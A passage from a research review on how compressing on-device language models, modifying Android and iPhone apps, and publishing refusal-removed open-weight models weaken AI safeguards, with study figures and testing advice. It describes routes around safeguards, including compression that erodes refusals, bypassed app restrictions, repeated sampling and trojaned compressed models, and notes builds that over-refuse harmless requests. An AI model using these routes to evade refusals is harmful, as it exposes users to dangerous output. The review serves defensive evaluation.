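| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points | 3 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points | 4 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points | 5 |

None of the six Q4_K_M builds moved by more than 3 points on the judge's measure, which is encouraging because this format is common on phones and laptops. However, one of them failed when Kadadekar combined all the safety checks.

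The smaller losses are less certain than the large ones. A 3-bit build of Llama 3.2 1B lost 13.6 points on the study's direct refusal measure, but the judge's labels showed no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S build. Keyword and judge counts of refusals can differ widely, with a gap of 65 points for one build. The AWQ and GPTQ losses are large on both the direct measure and the judge's. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers, its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the nine builds changed category.

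Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that takes less work to check than running a full safety test. Researchers have found that refusals depend largely on one pattern in a model's internal activity, known as the refusal direction. This direction was almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build as in the original, including the builds that had lost most of their refusals, so checking it would not have exposed them. The wording of refusals was more useful, because damaged builds opened their refusals in more varied ways. A score based on this variation flagged all nine damaged builds and one borderline build, and cleared 23 of the 45. But Kadadekar set the score's thresholds on the same builds, so its accuracy on others is unknown.

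The results show that an ordinary quality check can miss a severe loss of refusals. But the tests used single English requests, and most of the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the tests don't show how often this happens in the models that developers put on phones now.

### The same compression can make a model refuse more

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, about the largest that suit a good phone. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting their data. Kaya also tested an 8-bit build of each model as a control, to show how much the results change when compression does almost no damage.

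In one test, the 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave a reply identical to the original model's for only 8% of requests, and the judge's verdict on whether the reply was harmful differed for 9.6%. Yet the overall rate of harmful replies changed by only 0.7 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. A compressed model may therefore answer a request that the original refused without being less safe on average, so finding a real effect requires measuring the net change over many requests.

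Kaya then sent the models 400 jailbreak prompts. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit build with 34.8%. The original alone complied with 54 prompts, and the 4-bit build alone complied with 13. The 8-bit build's compliance rate did not differ significantly from the original's.

Rounding did not make the 4-bit Llama better at recognising harm. The model also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that Kaya had included because their wording resembles a jailbreak, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. Rounding seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests written in a certain style, so some legitimate users would be refused needlessly.

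Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction, but in a different test. Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue, which measures how easily a model recovers once a harmful answer has begun. The AI judge rated 18.0% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 24.2% for the 4-bit build. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points rather than 6.2, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). Many replies reached the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to count these as harmless. The same build showed no significant change on the ordinary jailbreak prompts, and the third model, Qwen3-4B, showed none in either test.

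### Does the size of the rounding error matter, or its pattern?

A 4-bit build might refuse less simply because any change to the weights as large as the rounding errors disrupts the model. Kaya tested this by adding fake rounding errors of the same size to the original weights.

In the earlier example, rounding turned a weight of 0.234 into 0.2, an error of −0.034. Mirroring the error reverses its sign, so the weight becomes 0.268. Shuffling gives the weight the error from another weight in its group. Kaya also replaced the errors with random noise of matching strength. If only the size of the errors mattered, all these versions would change the model's behaviour in much the same way.

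They did not. The table gives changes from the original in percentage points.

| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-3B: harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 8-bit build | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Shuffled and random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 4-bit AWQ build | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M build | −1.2 | +2.5 |

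The fake errors had almost no effect on average, and the mirrored errors moved both models the opposite way from the real ones. When Kaya scaled the real error up and down, behaviour changed almost in proportion. At half the real error, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points, but its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, so a developer who checked only that ability would have missed the difference.

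The direction of the change therefore depends mostly on which weights rounding moves up and which it moves down. That pattern differs between quantization methods, and even between settings of the same method, which explains why two 4-bit builds of one model can behave differently. The pattern probably doesn't explain the whole shift. In Llama, the three shuffled versions alone averaged about half of the real shift, and up to a third of that shift did not reverse when the error did. Six random versions also give only a rough idea of what a typical disturbance does.

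Kaya's measurements of the refusal direction lead to the same practical conclusion as Kadadekar's. Rounding moved both models along this direction as expected, but it also moved some builds whose behaviour hadn't changed.

### Why the studies disagree

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) got more reassuring results than Kadadekar. They tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and collected about 322,000 responses. The 4-bit builds used AWQ, which produced some of Kadadekar's worst results, yet the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before compression and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

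Kadadekar counted lost refusals, while Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks. A model that stops refusing may still give replies too vague or confused to help anyone do harm. But this can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because Kadadekar's builds kept their general quality.

A more important reason is probably that "AWQ" and "GPTQ" each cover many different builds. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by 22.7 points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. Kaya built the same model with other implementations of both methods. The AWQ build showed no clear change, and the GPTQ build complied with 5.2 points fewer jailbreaks. The prompts also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but a developer could not have inferred one result from the other. Some conversions also fail. Kaya discarded a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B that could hardly predict ordinary text.

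Other disagreements come from treating random changes as damage. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compression, and concluded that compression systematically degrades safeguards. Their headline figure is the number of refusals each model lost. They also report how many outcomes changed in either direction, and subtracting the lost refusals from that total gives the number each model gained.

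| Model | Lost at 4 bits | Gained at 4 bits | Lost after removing 20% of weights | Gained after removing 20% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Across all six models, the 4-bit builds lost 34 refusals and gained 46. This net gain doesn't show that compression made the models safer. The test counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, and harmful answers can contain those words too. Chance alone could also move a model's net result by almost 9 points, given 100 prompts and about a fifth of outcomes changing.

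The last two columns concern pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights instead of rounding them. Li, Huang and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, on the usual assumption that these matter least. Refusals might depend on some of those weights. With a fifth of its weights removed, Llama 3.2 1B stopped refusing 14 requests but started refusing 10 others, so there is little evidence that mild pruning weakens refusals. This kind of pruning also saves little memory unless the file format and the engine can skip the zeros.

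Small models seem somewhat more vulnerable to quantization than large ones. In Kadadekar's study, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B by 62 to 68 points and that of the 3B version by 21 to 23. *MOMAT* (2026) found that compression raised the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 3.0 to 4.4 points and slightly lowered that of a 13-billion-parameter model. The second comparison is weak because differences of this size could be due to chance. Neither study supports a rule that models above a certain size are safe to compress.

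Prasad and Pal think temperature deserves more attention than quantization. Temperature controls how randomly an engine picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, and at higher settings it sometimes takes a less likely one. In vulnerable models, high temperature made decisions much less stable, with up to 53.0% of them flipping at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. A lower temperature isn't always safer for a particular request. In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), Llama 2 7B refused at the default temperature of 0.9 but complied at 0.7, which is why the paper used 49 combinations of such settings for each request. On a phone, this instability helps a persistent user, who can ask the same question repeatedly without anyone counting the attempts.

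### What happens below 3 bits

Developers may be tempted to compress models further to fit phones with little memory. In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) used GGUF builds of models meant for phones to study attacks on the chat format, the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply. According to Kaya, failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. A very cheap phone would need both a small model and 2-bit compression.

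Ferrara also found a sharp change at about this level, but in much larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Ferrara asked the models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and measured how often they challenged, corrected or declined it, rather than counting refusals. This share stayed within 5 percentage points of the original model's down to 4.0 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points in every build at 2.8 bits and below.

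Some of that fall was malfunction, as the two most compressed ordinary builds of Qwen3.6-27B often just repeated the opening they were given. But a 2.2-bit build of Gemma-4-31B still wrote fluently and endorsed the stereotype 17 percentage points more often. A 1-bit model that its developer had trained to work at that precision also wrote fluently, and endorsed the stereotype 20 points more often. These two models' scores on standard tests of refusals and multiple-choice bias changed by only 3 to 8 points, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the change.

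According to Ferrara, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reported that between 6% and 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers became stereotypical at 3 bits. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ferrara's own finding that "3-bit" builds behaved well, because those builds actually stored more than 4 bits per weight.

### Compressing the conversation instead of the weights

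Developers can also compress the key-value cache, the data that the engine stores about each token of the conversation. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the cache that Llama 3.2 3B needs for a long conversation from half a gigabyte to about 115 MB, which is attractive on a phone. This compression leaves the model file unchanged, so a developer could test the file thoroughly and still ship an app that refuses less.

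Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested whether compressing the KV cache weakens refusals in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, keeping the weights at 16 bits. They measured the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity also rose so sharply that a developer would have noticed. Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 1% at 4 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits.

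A few channels of the cache can explain much of this variation. A channel is one position in the list of numbers stored for each token, and some channels have much larger values than the rest. If they share rounding levels with the other channels, the large values force those levels apart, as the weight of 3.7 did in the example above. When a model's refusals depend on channels with small values, rounding wipes out the differences between those values. In that case, giving each group of 64 channels its own levels solves most of the problem. In Gemma 2 9B, this cut the share of refusals lost at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%.

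Other models need a remedy that uses more memory. Xu and colleagues kept the first two of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers at 16 bits, which cut its loss of refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%. Phi-3.5 mini, the only model in the study small enough for a phone, lost 43.8% of its refusals with a 3-bit cache. To reduce this to 6.9%, the team had to keep 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits. They put the extra memory at 47%, but that is the share of layers left uncompressed. Keeping those layers at 16 bits raises the average from 3 bits to about 9, which triples the size of the cache.

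The measure counts only lost refusals, so the smaller figures probably include some random changes of the kind found in Kaya's control. Random changes cannot account for losses of 40% or 90%. Compression can also make a model refuse more safe requests. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5 9B largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with about half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

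### Compression does more damage in Korean and Arabic than in English

Testing only in English can miss some of the harm from compression. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports tests of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same harmful requests in three languages. The table shows how the share of safe answers changed after compression, in percentage points.

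| Model and 4-bit method | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, AWQ | +0.7 | −5.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 7B, GPTQ | +0.5 | −7.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | −2.6 | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | −4.6 | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ | −0.1 | −6.8 | −9.1 |

The average change was −0.9 points in English, −5.7 in Korean and −6.5 in Arabic. All six builds were less safe in both Korean and Arabic, but a developer who tested only in English would have concluded that four of them were as safe as before.

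Some of the lost safe answers became nonsensical or unrelated replies rather than harmful ones, and Al Hakim and colleagues counted these separately. Compression may have damaged the models' command of Korean and Arabic as well as their refusals. Nonsense can also distort results. In an extreme case, an incompatible 8-bit method left Gemma 7B producing only invalid replies, and the automatic judges for two English tests labelled every one a successful attack.

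The study doesn't cover Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian, Swahili or Hausa, or any model small enough for a cheap phone. Refusals in Swahili and Hausa tend to be weaker than in English even before compression, so compression could well weaken them more than it does in English, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Can a developer repair a compressed model?

Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. Their method scores each weight by its estimated effect on how the model handles harmful requests and stereotypes, minus its importance for general text. It keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4.

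In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary AWQ compression reduced the share of safe answers in Arabic from 31.9% to 24.7%. With protection, it rose to 89.1%. In Korean, the share rose from 15.2% in the original model to 66.1% with protection.

The repaired model did much better than the original, which is odd because protecting weights should at most preserve the original's performance. Rounding the remaining weights may happen to push this model towards refusing, which would fit Kaya's findings. If so, it might also refuse harmless requests more often, which a test made up of harmful requests can't show.

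The bigger obstacle on a phone is memory. By default, the method protects 60% of the weights by keeping them at 16 bits and compresses the rest to 4 bits, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight. A model with 3 billion parameters would need 4.2 GB instead of 1.7 GB, so it would no longer fit on the phones that needed the compression. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits and the size to 2.4 GB. In Llama 3.1 8B, protecting 20% still reduced harmful answers on two English tests, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

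*Q-resafe* uses further preference training to patch the safety of a quantized model. If the patched weights can stay at low precision, this method would suit phones better, because it would take computing time during development but no extra memory on the device. A developer can also avoid much of the problem by choosing another build. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows. For a phone with less memory, the developer can compare several 4-bit builds with little effort and ship the one that behaves most like the original.

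### Testing the build that ships

The developer has to test the exact file that users will receive, with the same engine, cache precision, temperature, chat format and built-in instructions, and test again if any of these changes. Results for the original model are useful for comparison, but they can't replace a test of the compressed one. According to Kadadekar, Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can deliberately build a model that misbehaves only after compression.

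The developer should give both versions the same requests, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in every language the app supports. An 8-bit build is a good control because it shows how many answers change when compression does little damage. If the app uses a temperature above 0, the developer should also send each request several times and record how often at least one answer is harmful.

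If compression changes whether a model refuses a fifth of the test requests, a tester needs about 300 requests to measure the net change in the refusal rate to within 5 percentage points, and about 850 to measure it to within 3. The tester needs that many for each language and each kind of request. For an app in five languages, this adds up to thousands of answers, which is manageable on a computer but would take days on a phone that needs ten seconds per answer. A sensible compromise is to run the full set on a computer with the same inference engine and model file that the app uses, then repeat a sample on the cheapest phone the app supports.

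Builds trained with simulated rounding need this testing as much as any others. Google trains its smallest Gemma 4 builds this way, which makes them strong candidates for cheap phones. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such training harmed safety more than rounding afterwards did. Google could avoid that harm by including refusals in the training data. The studies by Kadadekar, Kaya, and Prasad and Pal cover only models compressed after training, so the builds best suited to cheap phones are among those with the least independent evidence about their refusals.

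## What happens to safeguards when an app is modified and redistributed?

People who modify an app can remove any safeguard in its code, such as a word filter, an age limit or built-in instructions. The model's trained refusals stay unless the modifier also changes or replaces the model. Checks on a server keep working as long as the app needs that server. Much of this is inference, because nobody seems to have measured the safeguards in modified AI apps, but researchers have studied modified games and media apps in detail and have counted thousands of downloadable models with their refusals removed.

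### Why a modified app needs a new signature

An app's signature is tied to a hash, a short fingerprint of the APK's contents. Changing even one character of the app's code changes the hash, so the old signature is no longer valid and whoever modified the app has to sign it again with another key.

The new key prevents the modified app from receiving the developer's updates. Suppose the developer of a health app finds that its guard model misses some dangerous questions, and publishes a version with a better one. A phone with a modified copy rejects the update, so its owner has to wait for somebody to modify the new version or replace the copy with the original. *App-solutely Modded*, a 2025 survey of market operators and app developers, warns that the added features entice people to install unsafe, outdated versions of popular apps.

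A modified copy that still downloads its model separately from the developer's server could receive a corrected model, even though the app's code stays old.

A server can also detect a modified copy by its new signature. If the server requests attestation from the phone, it can check whether the certificate is the developer's and reject the request if it isn't. Many servers evidently don't check. *ModZoo* (Saavedra, Dutta et al., 2024) found that many modified apps still use the original developer's access keys for online services, so the developer pays for their requests. The developer of a cloud AI app could therefore pay for every answer a modified copy receives.

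Anything that runs entirely on the phone keeps working in a modified app, including a model packaged with the app. The app can probably still use a system model such as Gemini Nano. That model's trained refusals would then remain in place, because its weights are part of the operating system and the modifier can change only the app.

### What 13 markets offered in late 2022

*ModZoo* was the first large-scale study of modified Android apps. The team searched the web in English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian and found 423 markets. Between September and December 2022, they repeatedly collected apps from 13 of the most popular, which gave them 146,162 different files from about 48,000 apps. They matched 136,620 of the files with an app from Google Play, and for 88.6% of those they had the same version to compare.

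About 90% of the files differed from the official app in some way. The paper gives two figures for changes to the code and doesn't reconcile them. The first, 81,250 apps (68.1%), adds up the totals for the 13 markets, so it can count a file more than once if several markets carry it. The second, 75.0%, is the share of same-version pairs in which the code differed. By either figure, at least two thirds had altered code, which is where an AI app would keep its filters.

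Labels were a poor guide to which apps had been modified. Three markets labelled some apps as unmodified, but only 35.8%, 8.3% and 6.5% of those the team checked were identical to the Google Play file. In the market with 8.3%, apps labelled as modified were slightly more likely to be identical, at 10.0%. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a new signature is enough to cause one. But a user who avoids apps labelled as modified in such a market gets little protection.

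The signing certificates gave some clues to where the altered apps came from. One market signed most of its altered apps with its own certificate, and another market's certificate included the operator's name. The same certificates also appeared in several markets, which suggests that the markets copy from one another. However, most markets mainly used test or default certificates, which are unsuitable for publishing apps. Certificates with blank owner details were the next most common.

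Most people probably use these markets to get something for free. The nine most common categories were all games, and markets most often advertised free or unlimited in-game money, with more than 26,000 listings. Another 1,257 listings advertised "premium unlocked". These claims were often unreliable. Many apps were listed as ad-free, but only 3% had lost all their adverts and trackers.

According to the paper, 23% of modified apps asked for permissions that the original did not. This figure seems to refer to apps with changed code, because 38.4% of those had different permissions and 59.4% of that group had additional ones, which is about 23% overall. Some of the new permissions may have been needed for the modified features, but the team often could not tell what the permissions were for.

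The team also looked up the files on VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, and counted a file as malicious if about 10% of the programs flagged it. VirusTotal had results for 71% of the files from the modified-app markets.

| Group of apps | Flagged as malicious |
|---|---|
| From modified-app markets, code changed | 8.59% |
| From modified-app markets, code unchanged | 0.51% |
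| From modified-app markets, all | 6.82% |
| Google Play versions still available in March 2023 | 0.93% |
| Google Play versions withdrawn by March 2023 | 6.72% |
| Google Play versions, all | 1.70% |

The paper's headline finding, that modified apps are about ten times as likely to be malicious, compares the first row with the fourth. Comparing all the apps from both sources gives a ratio of four. The higher figure is more useful to somebody choosing today between a modified app and the official store's version, because Google has already removed many malicious apps from its store. The flags cover problems ranging from intrusive advertising to trojans, so 8.59% is not the share of these apps that steal passwords.

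These figures describe the apps on offer, not the apps people had on their phones. They also predate nearly all phone apps that include a language model. Their main use for understanding AI safeguards is to show how often modifiers change app code and how little the modified apps match their labels.

### Which changes worked

Saavedra and colleagues also installed 28 modified versions of ten very popular apps and games to see whether the advertised features worked. Whether a feature worked depended on where the original app kept it.

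Several modified games gave players unlimited in-game money, as promised. Modified versions of Spotify removed the adverts and let users skip as many songs as they liked, but none provided downloads or better sound quality, which are also part of the paid subscription. Modified versions of Telegram limited download speeds, as the free version does. A modified caller-identification app displayed every user as a paying member, but people using the genuine app saw no change.

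This is probably because someone who modifies an app can change any decision the app makes on the phone, but can't make a server provide what it reserves for paying accounts. They also shouldn't be able to change the filters, logs and account bans on a cloud AI provider's server.

This protection is lost if the developer leaves the decision to the app. In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models, mostly on servers. They could bypass at least one restriction, such as a limit on topics or on the number of questions, in 127 of them. This is the closest thing to a measurement of safeguards in tampered AI apps, but the researchers did the tampering themselves, so it doesn't show how often other people do it.

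### Market operators and the developers they copy

*App-solutely Modded* surveyed the operators of 14 Android markets and 5 iOS markets about modified apps. They reported doing little or no security testing of the apps they host. Nineteen operators is a small sample out of several hundred, but they had no obvious reason to make their testing sound worse than it is.

The team also contacted about 27,000 developers whose apps had appeared in these markets, and 717 replied. They reported lost sales and advertising income, extra server costs, more support requests, and damage to their reputation. Fewer than 3% responded, and developers who had suffered losses were probably more likely to do so, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how common they are.

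Developers can use United States copyright law to demand that a market remove a copied app. The team tested how 23 leading markets complied with such demands and concluded that the process is unusable at scale. Part of the difficulty, according to Saavedra and colleagues, is that a complaint covers only the versions the developer has listed, so the developer has to complain again after each update, potentially to more than 400 markets. The markets offering modified apps also change. Of the 60 with the most traffic, only 38 still offered modified apps three months later.

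Copyright is poorly suited to protecting safeguards because it lets a developer object to the copying of an app whether or not the copy is dangerous. It also may not protect the model if the developer used an open-weight one such as Gemma 4, whose licence allows anyone to change and redistribute it.

*App-solutely Modded*, the researchers' summary on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that developers often don't know about the tools that could make modification harder, or find them difficult to use. This is plausible because the median respondent was the only developer at their company. A sole developer who adds an on-device model would have to learn both model testing and app protection.

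### Modified apps also reach iPhones

Modified apps reach iPhones as well as Android phones. *iOSModZoo* (2026) found 89 third-party markets for iPhone apps and collected apps from the nine most popular over 11 months. Users could install these apps without removing the phone's built-in restrictions. The markets signed 78% of the modified apps with enterprise certificates, which Apple issues so that companies can give internal apps to their staff. Others relied on device-management profiles, which are meant for company phones and can let the market extract private data or install apps remotely.

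VirusTotal classified more than 1% of these modified iPhone apps as malicious, compared with less than 0.03% of apps from Apple's store. Light Blue Touchpaper puts the ratio at 33, compared with ten for Android. The iPhone ratio is higher because Apple's store has so few malicious apps. The modified Android apps were still several times as likely to be malicious as the modified iPhone apps.

Some people use such markets because they have no official alternative, not because they want to avoid a safeguard. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (Khanlari and Rahmati, 2026) describes third-party iPhone stores for users in Iran, where American sanctions and local censorship block access to Apple's store. An Iranian user who wants an ordinary AI app may therefore have to trust the same kind of distributor as someone looking for a free subscription.

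### How well do apps protect the models inside them?

Someone modifying an app who wants to change trained refusals has to change the model as well as the app's code. Most research on models inside apps is about whether a competitor could steal them rather than modification, but it gives some idea of how accessible the files are.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is the standard measurement, though it is now old. It examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone with the APK could copy them. The team reports that it could still get a readable copy of the model from 66% of the apps that did use protection. Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 347 apps, or 43% of all those with protected models, so the 66% figure probably covers only the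 apps the team managed to test. The models mostly recognised faces, identity documents and bank cards.

Researchers still rely on this study. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect language models on phones, cites earlier work for the claim that most apps leave their models completely unprotected, though Sun and colleagues found that 41% did. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a later study in which researchers were able to run 82.73% of the models they had taken from apps. This suggests that a copied model usually works outside the app it came from.

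Apple doesn't hide all of its own models either. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files collected from Apple's operating systems. These are small models for jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery use, not chat models. An ordinary app cannot change the models that come with the system, even if their weights are readable, because Apple keeps them in a sealed part of storage that the device checks when it starts.

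For AI safeguards, protecting the model from changes matters more than keeping it secret. If an app contains a copy of Gemma 4, encrypting the file hides very little, because anyone can download the same model from Google. The app instead needs to detect when somebody has replaced the file. It can compare the model's hash with the expected value before loading it, which would catch a damaged download or a careless replacement. But a determined modifier can remove this check, because it is part of the app's code.

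*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on AI models on phones and the available defences, and reaches a similar conclusion about protection in general. Developers can disguise the model, tie it to an authorised app or device, or run it in a protected area of the processor, but these defences are partial and reduce speed or convenience. The review lists generative models, which write text or make images, as future work.

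There is almost no information on how apps store language models. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) studied how developers build and maintain 149 open-source Android apps with language-model components. Most were small projects, and open-source apps are a poor guide to how commercial apps protect their models. Repeating the 2020 study on apps that contain a language model would be more useful than another count of models that researchers can copy. The new study could record whether each app checks the model file for changes, as well as whether it encrypts the file.

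### Can a watermark show that somebody changed the model?

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets owners recognise their model later. One kind makes the model give a prearranged answer to a few secret inputs. For example, an image model might give a particular wrong label to any picture with a small square in one corner. Ordinary users wouldn't notice, but the owner could send such a picture to a suspicious app and check for that label.

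App developers rarely have the expertise to add watermarks themselves, so *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that would let an app store add them to models already inside finished apps. It worked in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%). The team developed and tested the method on image models, and a language model would need a different kind of watermark.

Even a perfect watermark would only help prove who owned the model. It can't prevent anyone from changing the model or show whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because someone could weaken the refusals and leave the watermark intact. The owner would also have to find the modified app and test it, which is unlikely when people pass copies from phone to phone.

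To add the watermarks, the team had to change the model in each app and rebuild the app around it. If researchers working for a store can do this in four out of five apps, packing a model inside an app does little to stop other people with similar skills from doing the same.

### What a modifier could remove from an AI app

Someone modifying an AI app can alter a filter as easily as an advert. The same applies to an age check, a list of emergency phone numbers, a button for reporting bad answers and the instructions that keep a model on its subject. No study has counted how often people remove these safeguards, but the *ModZoo* results suggest that modifiers concentrate on changes that attract users. In an AI app, they would probably start with subscription prompts and limits on the number of questions.

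People who modify apps might remove safety filters next. Some users want harmful answers, and the smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models often refuse harmless requests too, so "fewer refusals" could be an attractive feature to advertise. Removing a guard model would also free memory, which could stop the app from crashing on a cheap phone, so the person who removes it may see this as a technical improvement.

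Trained refusals survive all of these changes because they are in the model's weights. If Llama 3.2 1B declines to write a scam message in the original app, it will probably also decline in a copy without the app's word filter. But app code also sets the temperature, the chat format and the built-in instructions, and changing these can affect whether a model refuses even when the weights stay the same.

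Replacing the model removes that last safeguard, or at least makes it unpredictable. Someone might swap in a model that refuses nothing, or a more heavily compressed build so that the app runs on a phone with 4 GB of memory. Even a well-meaning modifier could weaken the refusals without noticing, because some builds in Kadadekar's tests lost most of their refusals while their ordinary answers remained good.

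When a modified app runs its model on the device, users can expect at most the refusals trained into the model, and they can't easily tell whether those are still the ones the original developer built in.

### Models whose refusals somebody has already removed

People don't need to modify an app's model themselves to remove its refusals, because others have already published altered versions of many open-weight models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched the main public site for sharing models and counted 3,471 models from January 2024 to early March 2026 whose safety training had been intentionally removed. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of these models, an average of 2.4 each.

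The supply has grown quickly. People published about 89 originals a month over the first 22 months, then about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, after somebody released software that automated most of the work. These figures measure uploads rather than use, but the increase shows that removing refusals no longer requires much expertise.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, arrived at a much larger number. It examined the connections between 17,104 language models on the same site and classified 11,598 as "uncensored". The researchers checked a random sample of 84, and all of them fitted their definition. But that definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had refusal training. The most popular model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is one of these base models. Many people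 download a base model to train it for their own purposes, so adding up the downloads would greatly exaggerate the demand for models with their refusals removed.

The 10a Labs count uses a narrower definition but was checked less thoroughly. An AI model sorted the search results in a single pass, and nobody measured its error rate. The count also covers pages on the site rather than distinct sets of weights, and it leaves out other sites, private collections and files people share directly. The true total could be higher or lower.

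These models are a small share of those on the site. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) put the total at about two million models of all kinds, and the originals and compressed copies that 10a Labs found would make up about 0.6% of that. This percentage is a poor measure of access, however, because a user needs only one model that works and can find it with a keyword search.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't always make it comply. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which models with their refusals removed answered 74.1% of unsafe requests. The rest may include some real refusals and some failures to understand. The 74.1% rate is still far above the rates for the original models. In tests by Yi and colleagues, ten of the 13 small models gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of plain requests.

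Deleting an altered model from a site has limited effect once others have copied it. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models on their list had spread to five other platforms. 10a Labs found that the people who remove refusals and the people who compress the results are mostly different, with an overlap of 24%, so a compressed copy is usually in someone else's account and stays online when the original disappears. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. A hosting site could slow the spread of new copies by acting against the most active accounts, but files that people had already downloaded would keep working.

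These studies provide less evidence about cheap phones. 10a Labs reports that 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, the weights alone take up 1.7 to 4.5 GB, so the smaller ones would fit on a good phone, but most would be too large for a budget phone. The compressed versions are often in formats that phone apps can open. But the report gives no separate figure for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, the most realistic size for a phone with 4 to 6 GB of memory.

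There is also no count of phone apps that contain such models. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that use, recommend or default to them, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The projects are on a code-sharing site, many are chatbots and security tools for computers, and the study doesn't report how many run on a phone. Researchers could count the phone apps by searching a collection of modified apps, like the one in *ModZoo*, for language models and comparing any they find with the official and altered versions that are already public.

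## Do app stores and installation checks keep altered AI apps out?

App stores and the scanner built into most Android phones stop a lot of ordinary malware, but they don't reliably detect when someone has removed an AI app's safeguards. Google has begun requiring Android developers to verify their identity. So far it enforces this only for apps from seven stores in four countries, which leaves out the websites that offer modified apps. Google plans to cover every source during 2027, but the check will still only identify who registered an app and won't test the model inside it.

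### What each gatekeeper checks

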